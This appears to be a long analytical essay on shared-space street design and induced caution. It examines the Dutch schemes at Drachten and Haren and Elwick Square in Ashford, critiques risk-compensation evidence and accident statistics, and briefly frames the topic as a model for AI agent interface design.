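# Shared-space streets and induced caution as a model for AI agent interfaces

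## How removing signs and curbs is meant to make drivers careful

Shared space is a street design that minimizes the separation of vehicles and pedestrians by removing curbs, road markings, signs and traffic signals. Without them, a driver at a junction cannot be sure who has priority and, if the idea works, slows down and watches the other people there. Traffic engineers have argued since the 1980s over whether making people less sure of their safety makes them safer, and if so, which people and for how long. Designers of AI agents, AI systems that take actions such as running commands or sending messages, now face a version of this question, since they too decide how safe a user feels while the agent does something consequential.

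The term "shared space" has no agreed technical definition. Moody and Melia (2011), in *Shared space*, criticized the British government's attempt at one, which came with a list of "tangible indicators of sharing", such as pedestrians using the roadway. They asked whether a redesigned street that fails to improve how pedestrians move is still a shared space. Under such a definition, hardly any shared space could fail. They preferred to apply the term to streets "designed to minimise demarcations between vehicles and pedestrians", regardless of how people then use them, and only a definition like theirs allows a fair test. Schemes also differ in how much they remove. Many have a level surface, with the roadway and footway at the same height and no curb between them. But designers replaced the high curbs on the main street of Haren, near Groningen, with low ones, and they put a small roundabout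 into the Laweiplein, a junction in Drachten that became the best-known example.

### From the woonerf to Friesland

Dutch designers had deliberately mixed cars and people before. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Joost Vahl and others, worried that traffic was taking away children's freedom to move about, began removing standard signs, markings, curbs and barriers from residential streets. In 1976 the Dutch government adopted the approach, defining the woonerf (roughly, "yard for living") as a type of low-speed residential road with its own sign and guidance on the number and spacing of traffic-calming devices. In *Shared Space* (2008), the British architect and urban designer Ben Hamilton-Baillie argued that this success led to the woonerf's demise. Vahl had wanted to get away from regulation, but the woonerf was now regulated too.

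Shared space drops the official category and is used on busier roads than the quiet lanes Vahl began with. Haren's main street carries between 8,500 and 12,000 vehicles a day, and the Laweiplein about 22,000. Shared space also differs from ordinary traffic calming, such as speed bumps and narrowings, because it gives up two conventional assumptions: that the roadway is for vehicles and the sidewalk for pedestrians, and that people need signs and markings to regulate them. The engineer Garrick (2018) explained in *Care to Share?* that traffic calming adds devices to the road but keeps both assumptions.

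The person most responsible for this approach was Hans Monderman, a Dutch civil engineer and former accident investigator who became head of road safety for the northern province of Friesland in 1978. *The Traffic Guru* (Vanderbilt, 2008) describes how it started, based on interviews with Monderman. In the mid-1980s he went to the village of Oudehaske, where cars had struck and killed two children. His superiors considered bumps and warning signs ineffective or too expensive, so Monderman, at a loss, suggested making the village look more like a village. Workers took out signs and curbs, replaced the asphalt with red brick, and laid a shallow gray gutter along each side that cars could still drive on, so that the road looked five meters wide but had room for six. According to Hamilton-Baillie, Monderman recorded a fall in speeds of more than 40 percent, compared with about 10 percent for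 conventional traffic calming at the time. Monderman took these readings himself in a single village, so they help explain his belief in the method but are weaker evidence of how well it works elsewhere.

Hamilton-Baillie brought the idea to Britain through articles, lectures and street designs, and the European Union funded a joint project among several regions. Safety was never the only aim. In its final evaluation, the Shared Space Project (2008) traced its origins to interest in the quality, liveability and economic vitality of built places. An advocate may therefore consider a street successful because its cafés are busy, even if nobody has shown that fewer people get hurt there.

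### From fewer cues to fewer crashes

Monderman's argument connects the look of a street to the number of people injured on it through a series of steps, each of which can fail separately.

Monderman told *The New York Times* in 2005, in remarks reprinted in CNU's *Traffic engineer Hans Monderman is stirring debate*, that signs lead drivers to believe that the road is their space and that, if they behave as directed, "nothing can happen to you". Vahl said the only way to make a junction safe "is to make it dangerous". Without signs and curbs, drivers don't know which part of the street is theirs or who goes first, so they have to watch other people to find out.

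Monderman wanted people to feel uneasy. After the Laweiplein was rebuilt, students from a local engineering college surveyed residents, who thought the junction was more dangerous than before, although it had fewer accidents. Monderman was delighted. He told Vanderbilt that he "would have changed it immediately" if people had not felt less secure. Induced caution is a convenient name for the effect he wanted, the extra care that a designer deliberately produces by removing reassurance.

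Uncertain drivers are then supposed to slow down, and nearly all the later steps depend on how much they slow. Hamilton-Baillie and Jones (2005), writing for civil engineers, put the critical speed at around 30 km/h. Below it, drivers and pedestrians can hold eye contact, and above about 32 km/h, they reported, eye contact declines quickly. They linked this to evolution, on the theory that human bodies and habits suit the speeds at which humans can run, but this is conjecture and the argument doesn't need it. Their injury figures matter more. They put the share of struck pedestrians who die at 5 percent at 32 km/h, 45 percent at 48 km/h and 85 percent at 64 km/h. By those figures, slowing from 48 to 32 km/h makes a collision far less deadly, even if the driver and pedestrian never make eye contact.

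The reasoning is partly circular, because drivers can negotiate by eye contact only when they are moving slowly, and doubt about who goes first is supposed to slow them down. If the doubt slows them only to 45 km/h, they can't negotiate properly, and nothing replaces the signals that were removed. Perhaps for this reason, the countries that adopted the approach also put great emphasis on a maximum design speed of 30 km/h in all built-up areas, as Hamilton-Baillie and Jones noted. Some of the benefit in those places may come from the low design speed rather than from uncertainty.

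At low speed, people are expected to work out among themselves who goes first. Garrick retold Hamilton-Baillie's story about de Brink, a junction in the Friesland town of Oosterwolde that Monderman had rebuilt as a plain brick square. A traffic engineer and safety official watching it remarked with satisfaction on how many traffic violations were taking place each moment. Truck and car drivers, cyclists and pedestrians were crossing each other's paths in no legal order, and they managed it by watching one another.

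The last step in the argument is a fall in serious crashes. The Dutch accident counts need careful, separate treatment, but an early Danish case shows the kind of evidence advocates relied on. In the town of Christiansfeld, engineers removed the signals and all road markings from a central junction where crashes had killed or seriously injured an average of three people a year. Hamilton-Baillie and Jones reported that the number fell to zero over the next three years and that peak-hour queues got shorter. The old rate would have produced about nine casualties in that time, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But the engineers had chosen the junction because its record was bad, and places chosen at their worst tend to improve even if nothing is changed. The rebuilding also altered the paving, the lighting and the shape of the corners. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research,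 concluded that nobody had yet established scientifically whether shared-space designs are safer than traditional ones, and that this should be evaluated before they are widely used.

Monderman never proposed this for every road. He thought fast traffic, uniform rules and separation from pedestrians were right for the "traffic world" of highways. In the "social world" of villages and town centers, he saw drivers as guests who should behave as people do in any other public place. The plan assumes that traffic in a hurry has a fast network to use instead, and that drivers can tell when they leave it. At Opeinde, in Friesland, they pass under a large steel arch, beyond which the surface changes, the markings stop and the street lighting drops to pedestrian height. Monderman also wanted a study of traffic volume, junction geometry and the mix of cyclists and cars before anyone removed anything,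 and at some intersections in Drachten he "wouldn't trust this solution". Moody and Melia, one of whom interviewed him shortly before his death in January 2008, treated separate provision for walking and cycling as an essential corollary of his approach. British advocates left it out when they adopted the idea, so a British council could copy the paving without the network that was supposed to make it safe.

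### Risk compensation, weak and strong

Shared space relies on risk compensation, the theory that people take less care when they feel safer and more care when they feel less safe. Hamilton-Baillie built his case on the work of John Adams, a professor at University College London, who wrote in *Risk compensation deniers* (2007) that the theory underpins shared space. In the abstract of a talk at UTRC, an American transportation research center, Adams criticized ordinary safety engineering for assuming that road users will behave as before after improvements such as better brakes, longer sight lines and crashworthy cars. He held that risk compensation routinely makes this assumption false whenever people can perceive the change.

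The best-known early evidence of risk compensation came from cars. In the mid to late 1960s the US government made several safety features mandatory. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. The economist Peltzman (1975) argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* that these rules made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. He found no fall in total deaths. On his account, the rules protected people inside cars, but a rise in deaths among people outside them cancelled the gain. This matters for streets because, if he was right, compensation moved some of the danger from drivers to pedestrians.

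The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further with a theory he called risk homeostasis. He proposed that each person has a target level of risk, set by the advantages and drawbacks of careful and careless behavior. People compare the risk they perceive with this target and adjust their behavior until the two match, much as a thermostat holds a room at one temperature. The theory implies that safety devices cannot lower the accident rate for long, because only a change in the target can. To change it, Wilde favored paying people for staying safe. His article in the ILO Encyclopaedia describes incentive plans at two American mines, studied over 11 and 12 years, where the days lost to accidents fell to about 11 percent of the starting level at one mine and about 2 percent at the other.

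Writers often confuse risk compensation with risk homeostasis, but *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) distinguishes them. Risk compensation is a claim about behavior and actual danger, that one precaution leads people to drop another. Risk homeostasis is a claim about the mind, that people act to restore a preferred level of perceived risk. The difference in strength can also be expressed as the fraction of an expected safety gain that people take back. If engineers expect a device to cut deaths by a share E when nobody changes their behavior, and deaths in fact fall by a share A, that fraction is 1 − A/E. Wilde's strong version puts it at 1 in the long run, and the weak version puts it between 0 and 1.

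Most of the later evidence on car safety supports the weak version or an even weaker one. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) cited several researchers who had found that seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced occupant deaths, and noted that Peltzman had compared trends in published fatality data with economic and other variables. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some offsetting in their own time series, but the engineering effects of the devices appeared to "swamp" it. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on a richer data set and found "little or no evidence" of offsetting, so Peltzman's original result deserves little weight.

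Studies of individual behavior do find risk compensation, but not consistently. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?*, an article in a workplace safety magazine, describes a Dutch experiment on real roads with drivers who habitually refused to wear seat belts. When they buckled up at the experimenter's request, they drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. Findings on bicycle helmets conflict. The literature survey in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) includes one study in which helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with one on. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (2023) reports that Olivier and Creighton adjusted their estimate of helmets' benefit for possible risk compensation and got nearly the same result. In *Risk compensation and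 face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Yan, Bayham and colleagues used phone location data to compare behavior before and after American mask orders. People under an order spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and went to restaurants more, but the study could not determine whether transmission rose or fell on balance.

Nearly all of this work concerns adding protection, while shared space removes cues. The closest thing to a test of a cue without protection is a laboratory experiment by Gamble and Walker (2016), *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*. Participants were told they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet offered no protection in the tasks that followed, yet the people wearing it scored higher on measures of risk taking. If that holds up outside the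 laboratory, an object that merely suggests safety can make people less careful. The result offers some support for Monderman's view of signs, but scores on laboratory tasks are weak evidence of how people drive.

Advocates of shared space have sometimes relied on the strong version, risk homeostasis, even though it weakens their case. Adams was pleased that the British government's evidence report for its *Manual for Streets* named "risk homeostasis" among the most important variables to consider. But a driver with a fixed target for risk would not stay careful at a junction without signs or curbs. After crossing it fifty times and finding it less dangerous than it looked, the driver would speed up until the perceived risk returned to the target. Wilde's own evidence fits this pattern. In Wilde, Robertson and Pless's debate, *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*,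 the case for the theory includes countries that switched the side of the road on which people drive, where drivers were more cautious and accidents fell, but only until drivers saw that the danger was smaller than they had thought. Shared space therefore needs drivers to compensate only partially, or to face new uncertainty each time they meet a person whose next move is unclear. Monderman's emphasis on people over signs suggests that he was counting on the new uncertainty.

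### Who has to respond

Monderman's chain also assumes that people detect the danger and can respond to it correctly, neither of which is safe to assume of everyone on a street. A small child may see a car but misjudge its speed, an older person may judge the speed well but be unable to get out of the way, and a blind person cannot make eye contact with drivers. *Shared Space*, a project that set out to review collision data from schemes around the world, recorded the worry that some drivers would not or could not learn to give way, which might put old, very young or disabled pedestrians in more danger. Shared space also raises a question of fairness, because it shifts much of the responsibility for safety from the signal and the law to the people present. The most vulnerable of them stand to lose most in a collision and may be the least able to take on that responsibility.

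Advocates reply that ordinary streets cause these people problems too. Hamilton-Baillie pointed out that high curbs, bollards and guardrails create difficulties for children, older people and people with disabilities. According to Gross's summary in *Shared streets*, a 2005 paper by Hamilton-Baillie that drew on Adams also disputed that every accident is bad and suggested that people, especially children, need some exposure to hazards to connect with their surroundings. Monderman made an argument about drivers, telling Vanderbilt that when engineers build streets to withstand their most reckless users, everyone else starts taking more risks too, and that no street can cope with a drunk driver.

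The point about barriers is sound, but it supports improving curbs and crossings at least as well as removing them. The point about learning from hazards holds only for people who can perceive a hazard and survive it. Hamilton-Baillie partly conceded this. He praised a redesigned square in the Swedish town of Norrköping, but recorded that some older citizens and blind and partially sighted people were still uneasy there, and wrote that navigational aids for visually impaired people needed more development. The advocates' strongest answer is that the pedestrian's response hardly matters if drivers respond, because a car at 20 km/h is less dangerous to a blind person than a faster one, whether or not that person knows it is there.

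### Reassurance and protection

Much of this quarrel comes from confusing reassurance with protection. Reassurance is any cue that a person is safe, whether or not it protects them. Protection is anything that lowers the chance or severity of harm even if the person's level of care stays the same. On a drive with Vanderbilt, Monderman mocked a sign warning of a bridge that any driver could see. That sign protected almost nobody. A traffic signal reassures people, but it also keeps cars and pedestrians from being in the same place at the same time. A curb reassures pedestrians, deflects a slow-moving wheel, and gives blind people an edge to find with a cane.

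A small model shows why the difference matters. Let the harm that a person can expect equal the hazard multiplied by a care factor:

harm = hazard × care factor

The hazard is how dangerous the street would be if everyone took their usual care. The care factor is 1 when they do and falls as they become more careful. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Hazard | Care factor | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
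| Cue in place | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Cue removed; it only reassured | 10 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Cue removed; it also protected; the person can respond | 12 | 0.7 | 8.4 |
| Cue removed; it also protected; the person cannot respond | 12 | 1 | 12 |

Monderman had in mind cues that only reassure people, and removing one of these cuts harm by 30 percent. If the cue also protects people, removing it raises the hazard from 10 to 12, so they benefit only if they become careful enough to bring their care factor below 10/12, or about 0.83. People who cannot respond face a fifth more harm than before.

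Suppose that 2 percent of the people on the street cannot respond. Average harm is then 0.98 × 8.4 + 0.02 × 12, or about 8.5, well below the original 10. An engineer who compared injuries before and after would correctly count fewer injuries and report a success, even though harm to the 2 percent had risen by 20 percent. With these numbers, the average stays below 10 until about 44 percent of the people on the street cannot respond.

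The advocates' best answer is that safety also depends on the driver's care, so a blind pedestrian's care factor need not stay at 1 when cars slow down. In the model, if slower driving alone brought the factor to 0.9, that pedestrian's expected harm would be 10.8, still worse than with the cue in place. Drivers alone would have to bring the factor below 0.83 for the pedestrian to be safer than with the cue.

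## Drachten and Haren: accident counts before and after

The evidence that crashes fall as Monderman reasoned they would comes mainly from three places in the north of the Netherlands: the Laweiplein and the De Drift/Kaden junction in Drachten, and the Rijksstraatweg, the main street of Haren. In *Shared Space en de fietser*, Broer (2008) describes a visit to all three with Otto van Boggelen, who coordinated a Dutch center of expertise on cycling. The three designs have little in common, and two of them kept more regulation than their reputation suggests.

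### A roundabout, a brick junction and a main street

Until 2001 the Laweiplein was a large junction with traffic signals. People ran the red lights, sometimes with serious results, and long queues formed. The municipality replaced it with a roundabout that handles about 18,000 motor vehicles and 5,000 cyclists a day by Broer's figures, though Hamilton-Baillie put the number of vehicles at 22,000. Fountains and brick paving make it look like a town square, but Broer still found it clearly a roundabout and thought an unregulated square could not have handled so much traffic. White triangles on the asphalt require drivers to give way to cyclists. The designers left out mainly signs and separation. The roundabout has four signs, compared with about twenty under Dutch guidelines. Cyclists and pedestrians share the brick area around the edge, and small changes of level replace the usual 12-centimeter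 curbs.

De Drift/Kaden is closer to the popular idea of a junction without rules. In 1998 the municipality removed the signals and turning lanes and paved the whole junction in brick. About 15,000 motor vehicles and 7,000 cyclists a day now cross it under the basic rules of Dutch traffic: keep right, let oncoming traffic through before turning, and yield to anyone coming from the right. Koop Kerkstra, head of traffic for Smallingerland, Drachten's municipality, said the junction was "at the limit for the human brain". Monderman considered it his hardest project.

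In Haren the municipality rebuilt 800 meters of main street in 2003. The street carries 8,000 to 9,000 motor vehicles and 4,000 cyclists a day by Broer's count. Cyclists used to have separate paths but now ride among the cars on a roadway six meters wide, with a gutter, railings and lampposts along its edge. The street is fully shared at the former junctions, where brick runs from one building front to the other. But *Is de implementatie van Shared Space evidence-based?* (Wiegman, 2017) records that the municipality also lowered the speed limit to 30 km/h and marked the entrances to the area with roundabouts. The new footway had no proper curb, so it did not legally count as a footway, and the police could not fine drivers for parking on it until the municipality put up the standard blue sign.

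### Yearly rates and their margins

*Sinn und Unsinn von Shared Space* (Gerlach, Boenke and colleagues, 2008) lists the accidents at all three places year by year. Rob Methorst, one of the four authors, was a road-safety specialist at the Dutch transport ministry who feared that shared space could turn out badly for children, older people and disabled people, so they had little reason to present the idea favourably. The table below adds up their counts, excluding the year of rebuilding, and converts them into yearly rates. The last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the change, which accounts only for chance and assumes that accidents happen independently and at a steady rate within each period.

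| Place | Accidents | Before | After | Change in yearly rate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laweiplein | All | 41 in 1997–2000 (10.3 a year) | 17 in 2002–2006 (3.4 a year) | −67% | −82% to −40% |
| Laweiplein | With injury | 8 (2.0 a year) | 2 (0.4 a year) | −80% | −98% to 0% |
| De Drift/Kaden | All | 20 in 1994–1997 (5.0 a year) | 37 in 1999–2006 (4.6 a year) | −8% | −48% to +68% |
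| De Drift/Kaden | With injury | 1 (0.25 a year) | 9 (1.1 a year) | +350% | −38% to more than +1,000% |
| Rijksstraatweg | All | 80 in 1997–2002 (13.3 a year) | 17 in 2004–2006 (5.7 a year) | −58% | −76% to −28% |
| Rijksstraatweg | With injury | 10 (1.7 a year) | 0 | −100% | −100% to −11% |

Chance cannot easily explain the fall in total accidents at the Laweiplein. The fall in injury accidents looks even larger, but it rests on only ten accidents, and its range just includes no change. The improvement also lasted. *Shared Space: Leidt onveiligheid tot veiligheid?* (Faber, 2016) gives 23 accidents for 2002–2008, which leaves six for the last two years, or three a year.

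At De Drift the overall accident rate hardly changed. Injury accidents rose from one to nine, but the later period was twice as long. If the risk had stayed the same, at least nine of the ten injury accidents would fall in the later period about one time in ten. That is too often to conclude that the junction became more dangerous, and the figures do not support the claim that it became safer. Broer also reported no improvement there. Accidents with slight injuries or only damage happened occasionally both before and after, and a striking number involved cyclists. In 2012 the Friesch Dagblad, a regional newspaper that Wiegman cites, wrote that accidents there had become less severe and were now mostly "sorry accidents". This may be true, since a count of injury accidents does not show how severe the injuries were, but it is only the newspaper's impression.

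Haren has the best injury record. At the old rate, the street would have had five injury accidents in 2004–2006, but it had none. If the rate had not changed, there would be about a one in sixty chance of seeing no injury accidents in those three years. According to Faber, only one accident caused a casualty in the five years after the rebuilding, compared with about eight expected at the old rate. Broer reports two serious injuries in the six years before the rebuilding and none in the three years after, but this is almost no evidence of improvement because the old rate would have produced only one in three years.

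The Laweiplein, De Drift and Haren are the showcases of the shared-space movement. If all three had kept their old rates, they would together have had about 17 injury accidents after the work. They had 11, or six fewer. The Laweiplein had eight fewer than expected and Haren had five fewer, but De Drift had seven more.

Longer records at single junctions would not help much. If a junction has two injury accidents a year and a redesign cuts them by 30 percent, an engineer would need roughly 70 years of counts before the work and another 70 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the cut. Counts from about 15 similar junctions, for five years before and five years after, would give a similar chance.

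Advocates also credited the Laweiplein with better traffic flow, but this gain is best treated as unproven. Published accounts conflict, with some reporting that delays fell and others that they rose. Wiegman repeats Hamilton-Baillie's statement that the municipality's monitoring found more capacity and shorter delays. Broer pointed out that the approaches have no islands between the two directions of traffic, so drivers waiting to enter see later whether an approaching car is about to leave the roundabout, which can reduce capacity. The result may also depend on whether one measures cyclists' or drivers' delays, since cyclists with priority wait less and drivers wait for them.

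### Other reasons the counts might fall

The roundabout itself is the obvious rival explanation at the Laweiplein. It makes every vehicle slow down for a curve and eliminates right-angle collisions at speed, whether or not anyone feels uncertain. Moody and Melia argued that turning a junction into a roundabout reduces speeds and serious accidents in any case. In *Effects of roundabouts on road casualties in the Netherlands*, Churchill, Stipdonk and Bijleveld (2010) concluded that Dutch roundabouts built between 1999 and 2005, when the Laweiplein's was built, improved safety.

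The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 76 percent fewer injury accidents in a study of 24 roundabouts. At its old rate, the Laweiplein would have had ten injury accidents in five years. A 76 percent reduction would leave 2.4, and the actual number was two. By this rough calculation, an ordinary roundabout would account for nearly all of the improvement. The American figure may not transfer well to a junction with 5,000 cyclists a day, and with so few accidents, some extra benefit from uncertainty could easily go unnoticed. Still, the Laweiplein cannot serve as evidence for induced caution when a design that doesn't rely on it would be expected to produce the same result.

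None of the three before-and-after comparisons includes a control, so none can separate the effect of the design from changes in traffic, police recording or road safety generally. Drachten's ordinary roundabouts could have served as one, since the municipality, according to Faber, had decided to replace all the town's junctions with roundabouts. Broer noticed that cars seemed to go more slowly around the Laweiplein than around a conventional roundabout just down the road, and attributed this to the crowds and probably also to the tighter circle. Comparing several years of accident counts from both kinds of roundabout, adjusted for traffic, would have come much closer to isolating the effect of the missing signs.

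Regression to the mean, which may have exaggerated the improvement in Christiansfeld, affects the three places differently. Accidents caused by red-light running were among the complaints about the old Laweiplein, so some of the improvement there might have happened without the redesign. The municipality chose De Drift because the junction separated the shopping streets from the entertainment district. It had seen only one injury accident in four years, and if that was partly luck, accidents were likely to increase somewhat whatever the design. Regression to the mean explains little in Haren, where the municipality used major maintenance due on the road and sewer as an occasion to make the center livelier.

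The Haren figures have a different weakness, because the decline may have begun well before the street was rebuilt in 2003. Wiegman reports from an evaluation by the engineering firm Grontmij that accidents on the Rijksstraatweg fell in a straight line from 1994 to 2007. A line through the two averages in the table falls by about 1.4 accidents a year. If the street had about 21 accidents in 1994, that line would fit the whole period without any effect from the redesign. Faber adds that accidents rose in the year of the work, and that failure to give way caused 20 percent of accidents afterwards, a larger share than before. Shared space is supposed to make people better at negotiating who gives way, although a larger share of a much smaller total can still mean fewer such accidents.

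Both Drachten junctions lost their signals, but only the one with a roundabout improved, which could mean that the roundabout alone explains the improvement. Yet accidents also fell in Haren, where no signal-controlled junction in the middle of the street became a roundabout. Haren did get a lower speed limit and roundabouts at its entrances. It also has little more than half the traffic of De Drift, and most of that traffic moves along the street rather than across another stream. Mixing road users may reduce accidents where traffic is light and slow, but not where two busy flows cross. The three cases fit that explanation but are too few to establish it.

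### The people who felt unsafe

In a survey about the Laweiplein, 45 percent of respondents called the new junction unsafe, compared with 30 percent for the old one. This kind of unease had delighted Monderman. Cyclists complained of feeling unsafe at all three places. Methorst told Broer that welcoming such complaints was blatant nonsense. Letty Aarts, a researcher at SWOV, said the alertness that comes from feeling unsafe works only at low speeds, because at higher speeds people react too late.

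The theory also depends on the right people feeling uneasy, above all drivers. Faber surveyed 44 residents in Drachten and 52 in Haren, who felt less safe in the shared space than in traffic generally. In both places, pedestrians were the only group whose behavior varied with how safe they felt. A small self-report survey cannot show how drivers behave, but this result is the opposite of what an advocate would hope to find. Broer's observations at the Laweiplein point in a similar direction, since the induced caution he describes there came from cyclists. Almost all of them signaled by hand, because drivers could not otherwise tell until the last moment whether a cyclist meant to cross in front of them.

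In Haren the local branch of the cyclists' union complained that the design used cyclists as livestock to slow down the cars. Wim Eggens, the municipality's traffic adviser, answered that cyclists had been given back some power, and that if they did slow the traffic, "so what", since drivers were guests in the area. At De Drift some cyclists rode straight on, confident that cars would stop, while others hesitated for minutes. Van Boggelen thought the law of the strongest prevailed there. He said his eighty-year-old mother had no trouble with a roundabout where cyclists have priority but would find this junction difficult. Henk Veenstra, an official of the province of Friesland, replied that people needed some nerve but that drivers wouldn't run them over, and walked backwards across the junction to prove it. He crossed safely, but he was able-bodied and knew the junction, so this didn't show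 that it was safe for people like Van Boggelen's mother.

A falling accident count can conceal a loss of access, because some people respond to shared space by avoiding it. Wiegman, citing an evaluation of Smallingerland's shared spaces, reports that De Drift/Kaden had the highest rate of avoidance by older people, at slightly more than 25 percent. If a quarter of older people stop using a junction, accidents among them will tend to fall by about a quarter even if the junction is no safer for those who still use it. At De Drift, the count did not fall despite this avoidance.

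### Crossings put back and schemes kept

All three places eventually got zebra crossings, which contradict the principle of leaving people to negotiate because they give pedestrians legal priority. The municipality added one at De Drift after three months, having seen accidents and the difficulty older people and children had crossing. Cyclists use it too, and one father told Broer that it was the cyclists' crossing. At the Laweiplein, the crossings are set back slightly from the roundabout, as representatives of disabled people advised, but Broer saw most pedestrians cross beside the cyclists instead. In Haren, older people, parents and people connected with a nearby institute for the blind objected to the lack of a safe place to cross. The municipality gave in and also supported research on people with poor sight, which led to a walking trial with blind participants.

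Haren's original plan put cyclists on the roadway. After protests, the municipality also let them use an optional strip on the pedestrian side, but it removed the strip because people, including cyclists, disliked the compromise so much. The police agreed not to fine cyclists who swerved onto the footway to get around a truck that was unloading.

*De opbrengsten van 15 jaar Shared Space* (2013), by NHL-Kenniscentrum Shared Space, is the fullest assessment of Drachten and the villages around it. The municipality commissioned it from a knowledge center devoted to the concept, so any bias would probably favor shared space. The center concluded that the redesigns had demonstrably raised people's appreciation of public space, most of all in the villages. It found no objective proof that they had improved safety, only a general impression of benefit based on greater attentiveness and lower speeds.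 It recommended shared space above all for access roads with relatively little traffic where people live and meet. It also reported that compromises with residents had brought signs back in some places, and it advised the municipality to set aside money in every project for corrections after the work. Only 28 percent of the passers-by it surveyed knew anything about shared space. The method is meant to work on people who have never heard of it, but the center thought anxious road users needed more explanation, even someone to take them across by the hand.

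The Dutch record therefore supports SWOV's judgment that the safety advantage is unproven. CROW, the Dutch body that publishes road-design guidelines, wrote in 2011 that sound research on the effects was still largely lacking. Wiegman learned why by interviewing officials about schemes in Haren, Drachten, Haarlem and Arnhem. None of the four municipalities had based its scheme on scientific research. Officials in Haren relied on Monderman and assumed he knew the literature. Sjoerd Nota, who had been a trainee in Smallingerland and later worked for the knowledge center, described the approach at De Kaden as "just do it and see where it ends up". He added that municipalities would readily measure speeds but were hard to persuade to evaluate a project properly. Several officials doubted that general research could settle much, since every site is different. But those differences are a reason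 to study more sites, because a result from one unusual junction is even less likely to apply to the next.

Dutch municipalities have continued to develop shared spaces while debating where they are suitable. In October 2026, OOG Groningen's television item *Bouwstof #31* (2026) still listed Haren, now part of the municipality of Groningen, among local shared spaces, and experts in the item discussed where such designs do and don't fit. In neighboring Midden-Groningen, the consultancy XTNT was reviewing the municipality's shared spaces in December 2026, including the Kerkstraat in the village of Muntendam. Drimble's *Kerkstraat Muntendam veilig genoeg of maatregelen gewenst?* (2026) reports that the review is to determine whether the street is safe enough or needs further measures.

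## Elwick Square in Ashford: who gives way to whom

Researchers filmed what drivers and pedestrians do when their paths meet at Elwick Square in Ashford, a town in southeast England. Accident counts like those from Drachten and Haren cannot show this. Two studies of the square, carried out within about two years of each other, reached different conclusions about whether pedestrians could move around it freely. The British government based national guidance on one of these studies.

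### A ring road becomes a square

A three-lane, one-way ring road known as "the racetrack" used to circle Ashford's town center, with signals, guardrails and curbs separating pedestrians from traffic. In 2008 a design team led by the firm Whitelaw Turkington, with Hamilton-Baillie as an adviser, replaced part of it with two-way streets that meet at Elwick Square. Moody and Melia describe the square as a level surface of granite blocks with no marked edge between roadway and footway. It has a 20 mph (32 km/h) speed limit and carries about 11,000 vehicles a day. It also has three courtesy crossings, which look like crossings but give pedestrians no legal priority. Apart from lampposts, the main part of the square has no street furniture or planting for pedestrians to shelter behind.

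Elwick Square had between 723 and 863 vehicles an hour throughout the working day. British guidance from 2007 suggested that above about 100 an hour, pedestrians treat the path of the traffic as a road to cross rather than a space to occupy.

The early results sounded impressive. The lead designers revisited the scheme in 2010 for O'Rourke's article *Learning to Love Shared Space*, which reported that speeds had halved to around 20 mph or less and that there had been no serious traffic incidents since November 2008. Kent County Council found that year that most vehicles traveled at 15 to 20 mph. If speeds really halved, from about 40 mph, pedestrians were much better protected, because a collision at the lower speed is far less likely to kill.

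But the scheme also made a one-way road two-way, lowered the speed limit, and used paving and lampposts to make the roadway look narrower. Any of these changes could slow even a driver who was sure who had priority.

The casualty record is too short to add much. Ashford Borough Council's *Local Cycling and Walking Infrastructure Plan (LCWIP)* reports four road casualties between November 2008 and January 2011, or nearly two a year. With so few casualties, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 5 a year, and the plan gives no figure for the old road for comparison.

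### The MVA study and the national guidance

In 2009 the Department for Transport hired MVA Consultancy to develop "evidence-based design guidance" on shared space. MVA studied ten British streets and squares, including Elwick Square, and gave each a "shared space rating" based on features such as curbs, bollards, crossings, road markings and signals. Places with fewer of these features separating pedestrians from vehicles got higher ratings, and Elwick Square's was the second highest.

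Traffic was slower at the sites with higher ratings. According to the working-paper version of Moody and Melia's article, MVA's statistical model explained about two-thirds of the variation in speed (an r² of 0.65), and MVA's commentary implied that removing demarcations had caused the lower speeds. The department adopted this reading in its 2011 guidance for local authorities, *Shared Space* (Local Transport Note 1/11), which it has since withdrawn. The note told designers that less demarcation and fewer formal traffic features "both tend to lead to reduced speeds".

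Moody and Melia gave two reasons why the association doesn't show this. Causation could run the other way, because engineers may be more willing to remove curbs and signals where traffic is already slow. Also, the only physical features in MVA's model were those related to sharing, so it left out measures intended to slow traffic, such as narrowing the roadway or making it bend. If engineers tended to narrow a street when they removed its curbs, the rating's estimated effect would include the effect of the narrowing.

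The small number of sites is a further problem. *Measure No.22* (2016), a review of evidence on street design, records that MVA filmed all ten sites but installed automatic traffic counters at only six. Each site had a single rating, however many hours of traffic the counters logged, so the comparison rests on ten sites at most and perhaps only six. The review lists vehicle flow, pedestrian flow and demarcation as the factors in the analysis. If the model used one average speed per site, three variables unrelated to speed would by chance explain an average of 60 percent of the variation across six sites, or 33 percent across ten. An r² of 0.65 may therefore be little evidence of a real relationship.

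Comparing the same streets before and after a change avoids some of these problems. *Measure No.22* describes an evaluation of seven British home zones, which are residential streets inspired by the Dutch woonerf. Automatic counters recorded traffic before and after the work, mostly at the same spots, and average speeds fell in all seven zones, by 24 percent overall. This is much better evidence that redesigning a street can slow traffic. But home zones often combine level surfaces with speed humps and chicanes, and traffic volumes also fell, so even this result cannot be attributed to uncertainty.

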